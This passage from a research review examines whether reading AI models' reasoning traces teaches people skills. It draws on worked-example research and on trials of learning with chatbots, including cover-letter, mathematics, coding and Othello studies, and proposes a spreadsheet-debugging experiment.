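The length of a raw trace could cancel the main advantage of a worked example, which is that someone else has already done the search. The trace includes much of that search. Readers don't have to invent the attempts, but they do have to remember which ones the model has abandoned and which results still stand. That is hard over hundreds of steps. The summarised trace of Euclid's algorithm, by contrast, could be used as a worked example in a textbook.

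A raw trace looks more like the transcript of someone thinking aloud. Bisra quotes the psychologist Michelene Chi, who distinguished thinking aloud from self-explanation and described the output of thinking aloud as "a dump of the content of working memory". People who think aloud report what is on their minds without necessarily trying to make sense of it. Chi was writing about what speakers gain, not what listeners learn, but the distinction also applies here. A reader of such a transcript has to supply many of the reasons, which is the part novices find hardest.

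The false starts are harder to judge, since seeing why an approach fails could teach someone when not to use it. Barbieri and colleagues found larger benefits from correct examples alone than from incorrect examples, either alone or combined with correct ones. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025), which pooled 42 papers, found that people learned more from erroneous examples when the error was explained or they were prompted to explain it. Incorrect examples in a classroom are also labeled as wrong, whereas someone reading a trace may follow a mistaken step for several paragraphs before the model drops it, sometimes without giving a reason.

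Whether a reasoning trace suits the user's prior knowledge is largely a matter of luck. A teacher chooses problems slightly beyond what a class can already do, but people often use AI for tasks far beyond their own ability, and the trace may leave out much that they would need to know to follow it. An expert can follow it easily but has less to learn from it. The people likely to gain most know the field well enough to understand each step but haven't met this particular technique. For sensitive skills, that could mean a competent programmer with no background in security rather than a complete beginner.

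Selection and practice are easier to fix. A summary can leave out the clutter, but whether it keeps the useful steps depends on the instructions given to the model writing it. A user can hide the answer, try a similar case and then check the result against a new trace. Doing this repeatedly gives the user most of what the worked-example experiments provided, including the range of problems that Sweller and Cooper thought people needed.

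### Predictions for mental and hands-on skills

Traces should teach some people something about mental skills, such as finding the cause of a software fault or reading the clues in a photograph. A novice who reads a short, correct trace and then attempts a similar case should do better on an unaided test than one who saw only the answer, unless the answer already explains the method. The advantage should be clearest on cases with the same structure and much smaller on those that need a different approach. It should also shrink if the trace is long and full of false starts, or if the reader never practises. Reading one trace about a program fault might help someone recognise the same kind of fault elsewhere, but it wouldn't make them good at finding faults in general.

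A trial could prove this wrong in either direction. If people who only read raw traces did well weeks later on structurally different problems, traces would be better teachers than the worked-example research suggests. If people who read short summaries and practised did no better than people who saw only answers, traces would be worse teachers than it suggests. Experiments with AI-written examples come closer to such a trial. The older research alone can't reliably predict the effect size, because nearly all of the evidence for the 0.48 figure comes from school mathematics, where problems have clear types and definite answers, and few sensitive skills are that orderly.

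A reasoning trace will probably do little to improve a person's first attempt at a hands-on skill. People may learn from it which steps to take and in what order, which could prevent planning mistakes. But they can't learn from it how to control a movement or feel when something is wrong, and much of the tacit knowledge in laboratory work is of this kind. Repeated exposure might even make people more confident without making them more capable, although the evidence for that comes from video. Lasting improvement probably depends mainly on practice with the real materials and on feedback from a person or system that can see what the learner is doing.

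Many real tasks combine mental and physical skills. Planning a biology experiment and interpreting its results are mental skills, while handling the samples is a physical one. A trace could therefore make someone better at designing an experiment but no better at carrying it out. A written test of laboratory knowledge would detect the improvement in design but would not reveal that the physical skill was unchanged.

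## Do people keep what they learn from AI once it is gone?

Learners in the worked-example experiments had little to do except study the solution. People who use AI usually have a task to finish, and the model can finish it for them. Several research teams have therefore let people work with AI and then tested them without it. Some found that the AI users did better than people who had never had it, and others found that they did worse.

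None of these experiments isolates the effect of a reasoning trace, since most only compare having a chatbot with not having one. They do show whether people learn a method when they could just take the answer, and whether they can apply it to a new case. A few also show whether people still remember the method a day or a week later.

### Gains that lasted a day or a week

The largest experiments with a positive result are about cover letters. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,238 adults online. Everyone edited a poorly written letter as a baseline, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making text easy to navigate. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to rewrite a second letter with an AI tool that applied the same principles, to rewrite it alone, or to do no practice. For the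 test, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI, on a website that blocked copying and pasting.

People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than people who had practised alone (d = 0.38), although they had typed only about a quarter as much. The gap was similar on another unaided test the next day (d = 0.41). Lira and colleagues report that 87 per cent of people came back for that test, but their chart of the results covers only 1,294 of the original 2,238.

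To find out where the gain came from, they ran another experiment with 2,003 people, some of whom only looked at a letter that the tool had revised. These people did as well on the unaided test as those who had practised with the tool and better than those who had practised alone (d = 0.37), and they took about three minutes less. In a smaller group who took a second test a day later, the advantage over practising alone was d = 0.32. People seem to have learned from the example itself, as in the research on worked examples.

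The lesson probably mattered a great deal, because everyone had just learned the five principles and knew what to look for in the revised letter. Someone who reads a trace on an unfamiliar subject has no such list. The scoring also suited people who had seen the tool's work, because GPT-4o rated each letter on the same five principles that the tool applies. Human judges, who chose which of two applicants they would rather interview, showed a weaker preference for the AI group's letters, which won 54 per cent of their comparisons, against 50 per cent for letters from people who had practised alone. Practising alone was also a weak comparison, because a day later those people did no better than people who hadn't practised at all.

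A revised letter is an answer rather than a trace, but a reader can still see the method in it, such as shorter sentences and a list of the applicant's strengths. Lira and colleagues point out that the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem often doesn't reveal the process behind it. In those subjects, a learner needs to get the method from somewhere else, such as an explanation or a trace.

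In the first experiment of *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 1,200 participants practised high-school mathematics problems. Some saw only the correct answers, while others also saw explanations from an AI model. All then answered similar new questions without help. Those who had seen explanations did better, especially if they had tried each problem before reading. Kumar and colleagues also found that these participants used the strategies from the explanations on the test.

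Because participants were randomly assigned to see an explanation or not, this is good evidence that adding the method to an answer can teach people something they can use on their own. Of the experiments here, it comes closest to comparing a trace with an answer. But unlike a raw trace, the model wrote these explanations for a reader. The choice of method may matter too. For one question, GPT-4's ordinary explanation gave a correct but obscure formula, while a version told to act as a tutor suggested picking a value for an unspecified number, which made the problem easier. The tutor version seemed to help slightly more, though the evidence was weak. A model's trace may likewise use a method that suits the model but doesn't work well for a person.

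In a second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned less than people who saw correct explanations but more than people who saw only the right answer. People might therefore still learn something from a trace with errors, at least where its general approach is sound.

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it, then tested them immediately and again a week later. On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3 per cent of the questions correctly, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. On the longer second test, students without AI averaged 49.5 per cent, and access added 5.1 points. Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less on the second test. Students with access also cheated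 more often on the first test, which the researchers estimate could explain up to a third of the immediate gain.

The multiple-choice questions covered facts and concepts, so they mainly tested what these students knew about a subject. Their essays come closer to testing a skill. When everyone wrote a second essay without AI a week later, graders gave the students who had used AI before higher marks for style (by 0.30 standard deviations) and relevance (0.26). Their marks for overall quality were also higher, by 0.20, but chance could explain that difference.

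*Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, found a similar result. When the agents' AI assistant had outages, they still performed better than they had before getting it. Their job gave them constant practice, since every suggestion concerned a real customer whose response they could see. The outages were unplanned, however, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

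### Losses when the AI did the practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known loss, from a school experiment. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a version that gave hints but withheld full solutions, and some had only their books and notes.

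The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, from 0.321 to about 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hint version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores almost unchanged. Hints therefore prevented the loss, but students who had them learned no more than students with books.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines the cause. Students most often asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer. The chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, and most of its mistakes were in logic. Those mistakes lowered practice scores, but the researchers found no sign that seeing a faulty method in practice hurt students on the matching exam problem. If students had studied the faulty method, they would probably have repeated it on the exam. They would also have caught more of the chatbot's mistakes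 in arithmetic, which they knew well, than in logic, yet both kinds lowered practice scores by similar amounts. Most students seem to have copied the answers without working through the steps.

This counts against the idea that people learn from whatever appears on their screen. Those students would have ignored the steps in a trace too.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss among adults. They asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (d = 0.74) and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

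Anthropic's account of the trial gives average scores of 50 and 67 per cent, so its headline figure of 17 per cent means percentage points. Bastani and colleagues also report a loss of 17 per cent, but theirs is a proportion of the comparison group's score and equals only about 0.19 standard deviations. Measured in standard deviations, the developers' loss was nearly four times as large, but it is much less certain. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, and a pilot with 20 people had estimated it at 1.7.

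The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they improved. This matters for sensitive skills because finding a security flaw also involves working out why a program misbehaves. Someone who watches an agent do that work misses the practice these developers apparently learned from.

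*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the people had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 73 per cent solved and 11 per cent skipped among the others.

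Part of that gap may come from the researchers' decision to exclude anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, since a weak participant with AI could easily solve three. In the second trial they used an unaided pretest instead. The gap in solved problems shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76 and 89 per cent, and the AI group again skipped more.

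Most adults have already learned fractions at school, so these trials measure practice and willingness to try more than learning a new skill. Participants also earned the same pay for right and wrong answers, so the trials are a poor guide to someone who badly wants to learn. They do show how quickly people with little reason to persist can stop trying.

The table puts the main results on one scale. Positive numbers mean that people who had used AI did better on the unaided test.

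| Study | Participants | Unaided test | Gap the same day (d) | Gap later (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues | 2,238 adults | A new cover letter | +0.38 | +0.41 after a day |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Facts and concepts | +0.27 | +0.27 after a week |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 students | Similar mathematics problems | −0.19 | Not tested |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Quiz on a code library | −0.74 | Not tested |
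| Liu and colleagues, second trial | 667 adults | Similar fraction problems | −0.19 | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, third trial | 201 adults | Reading comprehension | −0.42 | Not tested |

None of the trials that found a loss tested people again on a later day, so we don't know whether the losses last. Contractor and Reyes cite two other studies that measured retention, the cover-letter research and a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, and both found gains. The second found an advantage of 0.41 standard deviations on a code-modification test given a week later. So lasting gains are possible in technical subjects as well as in writing.

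The losses mean that people learned less than they would have by practising without AI, but they may still have learned something. The developers who used AI answered about half the quiz correctly, on a library they had never used before, although nobody tested them on it beforehand. Teachers and employers are right to compare AI with ordinary practice. For sensitive skills, it matters more whether people can do something they couldn't do before, or couldn't have learned from a book or a search engine, because someone could learn inefficiently from AI and still become more dangerous.

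### Studying an example or delegating the task

Much of the disagreement between these trials makes sense given what people did with the AI. Someone can delegate a task to a chatbot and just take the result. They can also study the same reply as an example, which means trying to understand how the result came about and ideally attempting something similar.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted the AI users by their habits:

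| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24 |

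The developers in the top row and those who had the assistant write everything saw similar code, and differed mainly in whether they then asked about it. The groups are tiny, so the exact scores mean little, but the overall gap is large. Weighted by group size, the 12 developers who tried to understand averaged about 69 per cent, and the 12 who mostly relied on the assistant averaged about 33. Developers without AI averaged 67, about the same as those who used it thoughtfully, so the trial provides little evidence that the assistant taught them anything extra.

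Contractor and Reyes found a similar division in their students' chat logs. About 49 per cent of AI users worked with the chatbot, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32 per cent had it do the work for them. Delegating raised essay quality by 0.54 standard deviations while the students had AI, but by only 0.02 a week later. Asking for explanations barely improved the first essay. On the knowledge test a week later, students who had asked for explanations kept a gain of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for those who had delegated, though neither gain is clearly distinguishable from zero.

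In the second fractions trial by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent of people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 per cent of the problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. The few who had the assistant but never used it solved 89 per cent.

The cover-letter experiments fit this account, even though the tool did the rewriting, which looks like delegation. Its output was also a good example of the principles people had just learned. People who only viewed a letter had nothing to delegate, but they still learned something from the example.

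People's goals probably influenced how they used the AI. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn a topic and gave them lottery tickets for correct test answers. Shen and Tamkin's developers knew that a quiz would follow but were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could. In the Turkish school, practice scores counted towards final grades, so students had a reason to copy. With sensitive skills, someone who wants to find where one photo was taken is in much the same position as the developers. Someone who wants to get good at this has more reason to ask why each clue matters and to try the next photo alone. The same person could have either goal at different times.

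Contractor and Reyes see the same pattern in a pooled analysis of their own results and 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the learner's practice, and gains from those where it acted as a coach. But the studies differ in many other ways, including subject, age group and what the comparison group did, so the AI's role may not explain the whole difference.

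### Thinking aloud to the model

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined these habits message by message. In their main test, 111 people who did not consider themselves skilled at the board game Othello played the end of a game with a GPT-5.5 coach, then played two similar endings alone. The coach already had the best move and would give it to anyone who asked. AI models labelled each message by what the player was doing, such as stating their own reasoning or asking for a move.

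In the unaided games, players who had stated their reasoning in a larger share of their messages tended to finish with more discs (a correlation of +0.36), while those who had asked for a move more often tended to finish with fewer (−0.22). While the coach was available, players who asked for moves more often tended to do better (+0.38), and stating one's reasoning was almost unrelated to results. As in the school experiment, how well people did with the AI was a poor guide to how well they could do without it.

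These correlations are fairly modest, and they aren't effect sizes like the figures from the randomised trials. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 13 per cent for +0.36 and about 5 per cent for −0.22. Most of the difference between players was unrelated to how often they did either of these things.

The bigger limitation is that players chose how to talk to the coach. Someone who enjoys working out a position may both explain their thinking and play better later, and might have done just as well without a coach. Siyan and colleagues checked whether earlier ability explained the result by adjusting for each player's first move before the coach appeared, their confidence in that move and their rating of their own skill. The link between explaining and later play remained, but they acknowledge that these measures can't rule out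 a general tendency to engage with the board. Forcing a less engaged player to think aloud might therefore do little.

They also replayed real conversations with some messages reworded. Asking directly for the next move made the AI more likely to supply it, while asking about the previous move made it more likely to describe the board. The replays show that wording affects the reply, but not whether a different reply would have changed what the player learned.

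A separate group of 100 people played all three endings without AI. Overall, the players who had used the coach finished the unaided games with 0.25 more discs than this group, out of 64 on the board, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had stated their reasoning in at least 40 per cent of their messages finished with 1.78 more (d = 0.59). They may have learned from the coach, or players who explain their reasoning may do better anyway.

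Better play in this study was linked to the player's own reasoning, but a trace contains the model's reasoning. The closest thing to a trace was perhaps the coach's description of the position, because it showed players what to look at. These descriptions correlated with better unaided play (+0.23), while replies that named the best move correlated with worse play (−0.24). These comparisons were exploratory, and a human coder agreed only moderately with the AI models about which replies described the board.

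Two randomised trials support part of the same account. Bastani and colleagues assigned classes to a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints, and only the classes given answers showed the loss. Kumar and colleagues assigned people to try a problem before or after seeing the solution, and explanations helped most when people tried first. These trials make it more plausible that a learner's own effort matters, but neither tested whether stating one's reasoning to a model improves later performance.

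### What a trace might add

A trace would probably add little to what people learn when they delegate. Many of them already have some of the method on the screen, or could ask for it, but take only the result. Agents may make this kind of delegation more common. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents than from chatbots, because users no longer have to think about what to ask. An agent's tool-use trace could record every step of the work while the user does something else.

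People who want to learn are more likely to read a trace, but in most of these studies they could also ask the AI to explain its answer, so they would lose little without the trace. This might not be true for sensitive subjects. If a model carries out a task but refuses to teach the method, its trace may be the only place where the method appears. None of these trials included a model that refused to explain.

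The trials also tested fairly easy kinds of transfer: people wrote another cover letter, solved another fraction problem or played another ending with the same strategic ideas. Like the early algebra experiments, these trials give little reason to expect a method to carry over to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

Most participants also used the AI in a single session. Someone who does the same kind of task with AI every week would see a wider range of examples, but might also get into the habit of handing the work over. Lira and colleagues leave open how repeated use affects learning. The best evidence here that it can help comes from the support agents, who had to use what they learned with the next customer.

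## What happens when people are shown the trace itself?

The learning trials mostly compared having a chatbot with not having one. In other experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, researchers showed people the model's reasoning and compared this with showing only the answer or displaying the reasoning in another way. They measured how well people did with the AI, how much they trusted it, whether they noticed its mistakes, and whether they could describe what it had done.

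No published experiment appears to have shown people a reasoning model's traces and then tested them on new problems without AI. These studies therefore offer evidence on whether people read and can follow a trace, which they must do to learn from it, but not on whether they learn.

### An answer, a summary or a full trace

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Explaining Too Much?*. They gave 559 US adults ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, an entrance exam for American law schools. One problem asks which of five statements, including one that jumbo shrimp may not be very big, most closely parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

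Everyone had an AI chat window beside the problems and had to consult it at least once per problem. One group of 187 people saw only the model's answers. Another 189 saw a short summary of the reasoning with the answer. The remaining 183 saw the full trace first and had to press a button to see the answer as well.

| Average per person | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
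| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Time for the whole study (minutes) | 43 | 59 | 51 |

Compared with answers alone, summaries made almost no difference to scores (d = −0.05), while full traces lowered them by about half a standard deviation (d = −0.54, or −0.48 compared with summaries). By a rough calculation based on the group sizes, the true effect of summaries is between a loss of 0.25 standard deviations and a gain of 0.15, so a small benefit is still possible.

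Both kinds of trace raised trust, by 0.26 to 0.30 standard deviations, and made the chatbot more enjoyable to use. In all three groups, people overestimated their scores on average, and their guesses were almost unrelated to their actual scores (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). The full-trace group thought they had done as well as the others, so their overestimate was the largest, at 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group. If people are equally poor at judging what they have learned, we can't rely on users who say that reading traces taught them a skill.

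Participants also described how they had used the chatbot. In the full-trace group, about 35 per cent mainly took its answers, 31 per cent let the reasoning guide them through the problem, and 21 per cent worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's. Another 10 per cent found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the model to "dumb it down". In the summary group, 28 per cent mainly took the answers, 39 per cent used the summary as a guide, and 29 per cent compared it with their own reasoning. Worked-example research suggests that the people who tried each problem first, a minority in both groups, were the most likely to learn something.

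### Why the full traces may not have caused the drop

The full-trace group also used a different model from the other two groups. Those groups got answers and summaries from GPT-5, but its raw traces are hidden, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, for the full traces. They chose ten problems on which the two models scored equally, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, and the models may not have answered those equally well.

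Another difference was the button, which Fernandes and colleagues added so that people would think about the reasoning before seeing the answer. They argue that this should have helped, which would make the drop in scores more striking. But the button could also have lowered scores, because someone who misread a long trace and never pressed it would have missed a correct answer that the other groups saw automatically.

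The choice of problems matters even more, because both models were right on only five of the ten. Anyone who copied every answer would have scored 5. The full-trace group averaged 5.46, closer to 5 than the other groups, which suggests that they followed the model more closely. If the model had been right on nine problems, following it closely would probably have raised their scores. The experiment is better evidence that a long trace can lead people to accept wrong answers than that traces make people worse at solving problems.

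These problems also made the traces poor lessons, because about half led to a wrong answer and nothing marked which ones.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because GPT-5 produced both. The summary group took 16 minutes longer on average, but they spent some of that time answering extra questions about the reasoning after each problem. The extra time didn't improve their scores.

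None of these scores measured learning, because everyone could use the AI on all ten problems. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't address long-term learning. Practice scores are a poor guide to learning, so the full-trace group might have learned the most or nothing.

### Trust can rise without any learning

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found that people deferred more to an AI that showed its reasoning, even when they had good reason to overrule it. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions to work out what made a good candidate, then judged 40 new candidates. For each one, they decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned money for every correct decision.

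For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the two ratings the AI had, education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others in the formula that determined the correct answers. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

Participants saw no reasoning, a brief version of Gemini's reasoning, or a longer version with three arguments for the same recommendation. The researchers prepared both versions by shortening and tidying the raw trace.

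| Measure | No reasoning | Brief | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreement with the AI, when people knew more (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The extra rating improved decisions in all three groups, but it helped people less if they had seen the AI's reasoning. The effects were small, and people mostly used what they knew. Longer explanations were no more persuasive than brief ones. When people had the same information as the AI, deferring to it made them slightly more accurate, because the AI was better at the task.

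This experiment came close to testing learning. Participants made their first decision about each candidate on their own, so those decisions could show whether people who kept seeing the reasoning became better judges. However, the researchers gave no feedback between candidates, to keep the groups from learning at different rates, and the results they discuss are about the final decisions.

Seeing a chatbot's "thinking" may also make people trust it more, even if the display shows no method. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that gave advice on habits and difficult feelings. Before some replies, a panel of "thinking" appeared for five seconds. It stated the chatbot's aims, such as making the user feel supported or relying on evidence, but didn't work through the problem. The chatbot had the same instructions for writing the advice in every group.

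People who saw supportive aims found the chatbot warm and caring, and people who saw aims about expertise found it competent and trustworthy. Those who saw no thinking described the chatbot as unengaging. None of these displays contained a technique, so greater trust can't be a sign that someone has learned one.

### Can readers follow the steps?

To learn a method from a trace, a reader has to notice when part of it is wrong or missing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person read one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. The researchers planted an error in some of the chains and asked each person whether theirs contained one.

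People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of reasoning chains that contained contradictions and 66.3 per cent of those with invented details, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound chains, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by almost 40 per cent compared with neutral wording. People's trust in the system correlated strongly with whether they agreed with its verdict (0.82).

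A learner may copy a procedure with missing steps and find out only when it fails. Missing steps might be easier to notice in technical work than in moral arguments, since leaving out a technical step often makes the next one impossible. But Park and colleagues asked people to look for errors, so ordinary users may catch fewer.

The way a model lays out its reasoning also matters, and people don't always prefer the layout that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people recruited through university classes compared six formats. GPT-5 wrote all the traces, which covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and the researchers planted an error in some of them.

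| Format | Preferred overall (%) | Found the planted error (%) | Saw an error in a correct trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 | 95.5 | 7.7 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22 | 90.5 | 20.8 |
| A general template, then its use | 14 | 52.2 | 17.4 |
| The majority result of several attempts | 0 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| A direct answer | 6 | 60.0 | 12.5 |

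Plain reasoning gave the best results on both error measures, though slightly more people preferred a plan followed by its execution (13 against 11).

Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Participants agreed only weakly with each other, with scores between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a bad sign for learning, because a person who can't tell which step solved the problem will struggle to reuse it. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, so finding the important step in a raw trace with hundreds is probably harder.

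In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to make the steps easier to use. A model divided its solutions to math word problems into steps that each made sense alone, with links to the earlier steps they relied on. Users could click a link to see where a number came from or correct a single step. Eighty people checked four solutions, two of them wrong, in either this format or ordinary step-by-step text.

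People rated the new format easier to use than ordinary text (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they correctly judged whether the solution was right 62 per cent of the time with the new format and 68 per cent with ordinary text. Among people who spotted a wrong solution, their corrections led the model to the right answer 36 per cent of the time with the new format and 60 per cent with ordinary text. Neither the difference in judging solutions nor the difference in correcting them was statistically significant, and the second is based on only 37 people. The new format was about three times as long, which may have cancelled out its advantages.

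*ReTrace* came closer to measuring whether people understood a method. Its 18 participants each studied three traces from DeepSeek-R1, one as raw text and two in interactive displays. The displays grouped the steps into phases with short summaries, and participants could open a phase to read the original text.

When people described the model's strategy, the median quality score was 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1 with the raw text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". People also estimated how much of the trace the model spent checking its work. The median error fell from 14.6 percentage points with the raw text to 0.3 with the displays, but the displays made this easy by showing the proportion. They didn't make people significantly faster.

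One problem shows why a raw trace can be a bad lesson. The model had to work out from a passage about a medieval war how many years separated a truce that expired in 1410 from a treaty in 1422. This takes one subtraction, but checking and revising made up 88.3 per cent of the steps in the trace, and a reader would have to find the subtraction among the repeated checks.

Other interactive displays have helped people during the task. *Interactive Reasoning* let 16 people edit a model's reasoning, which helped them stop it when it went wrong and understand its answers. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people checked reasoning more accurately and quickly with three interactive formats than with plain text. Organising a trace for readers therefore seems worthwhile, even though the static formats in Lim and colleagues'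 experiment and the longer traces in Schröppel's had no such benefit.

Understanding how a model solved one problem is different from being able to solve another. The participants in *ReTrace* could look at the trace while they described its strategy, and nobody asked them to use that strategy afterwards. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) collected ratings of how readable people found traces, but these ratings don't measure whether people could solve another problem either.

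### The closest existing test of learning

An older study with a simulated AI, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), did test people without help on new questions. Participants chose which of two meals contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each nutrition fact, such as avocados being high in fat, was relevant to three questions about different meals. Participants answered the first without help, the second with AI assistance and the third without help, so the researchers could see whether they had learned the fact.

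They tested three ways of giving assistance:

| What the AI provided | Participants | Better decisions with AI? | Learned the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 251 | Yes | No |
| The same, but only after people had made their own choice | 268 | Yes | No |
| An explanation without a recommendation | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina think people learned from the explanation alone because they had to use it to reach a decision. When the AI also recommended a meal, people could follow the recommendation without thinking about the reason. Even choosing a meal before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't solve this, although one might expect this to make people more curious about the explanation.

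Chatbots usually show a trace together with an answer, which resembles the arrangements that taught people nothing. Fernandes and colleagues' button made the full-trace condition more like the arrangement that worked, because people saw the reasoning before the answer, but the researchers didn't test what participants learned. A user who wants to learn could do something similar by reading the trace only as far as the last step and working out the answer alone.

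The experiment only loosely resembles reading a reasoning trace, though. The explanations were one sentence long and always correct, and people had to remember a fact rather than a technique. The final questions came in the same session, so we don't know whether the learning lasted. Kumar and colleagues' participants did learn from explanations shown with the answers, but they were practising for a test. Gajos and Mamykina's participants were making decisions and might not have been trying to learn.

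An explanation's content can matter as well as its timing. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that showed how the AI's reasoning differed from what a person would probably think. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making decisions less accurate. A trace will address a reader's likely mistake only by chance.

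### The missing experiment

A trial could directly measure what traces teach by using a harmless skill, such as finding the faulty formula behind a wrong total in a spreadsheet. This is somewhat like finding flaws in software, because it involves following clues, testing possible causes and checking a repair. The best participants would be people who use spreadsheets but have never learned a method for tracing errors.

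One model would first find the faults in a set of spreadsheets, and the researchers would keep only its correct solutions. They would then randomly assign people to three groups:

- **Answer only:** people see which formula is wrong and what it should be.
- **Summary:** people see the same answer with a short account of how the model found the fault.
- **Raw trace:** people see the same answer with everything the model wrote while looking for it.

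The summaries would come from the same raw traces, so the model and its solutions would be identical in all three groups. Everyone would see the answer in the same place, without having to press a button. Everyone would also get the same amount of time with each spreadsheet, because a group might otherwise do better just from studying longer. Nobody could ask the model follow-up questions, because its replies might teach the method to the answer-only group.

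Three weeks later, everyone would look for faults in new spreadsheets without using AI. Some spreadsheets would have the same kinds of fault as before, and others would need a different approach, to test how far the method transfers. A shorter test on the first day would show how much people learned at first and how much they later forgot. Supervision would be important because people at home could easily ask a chatbot for the answers. Schröppel excluded 36 people for repeatedly copying text, even after a warning.

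The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. By convention, they might want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it exists (the power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the 80 per cent power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. The last column below allows for 13 per cent of participants dropping out, the rate Lira and colleagues reported after one day. More would probably drop out over three weeks.

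| Effect to detect (d) | People in each group | Total for three groups | Total to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 300 | about 345 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 534 | about 615 |
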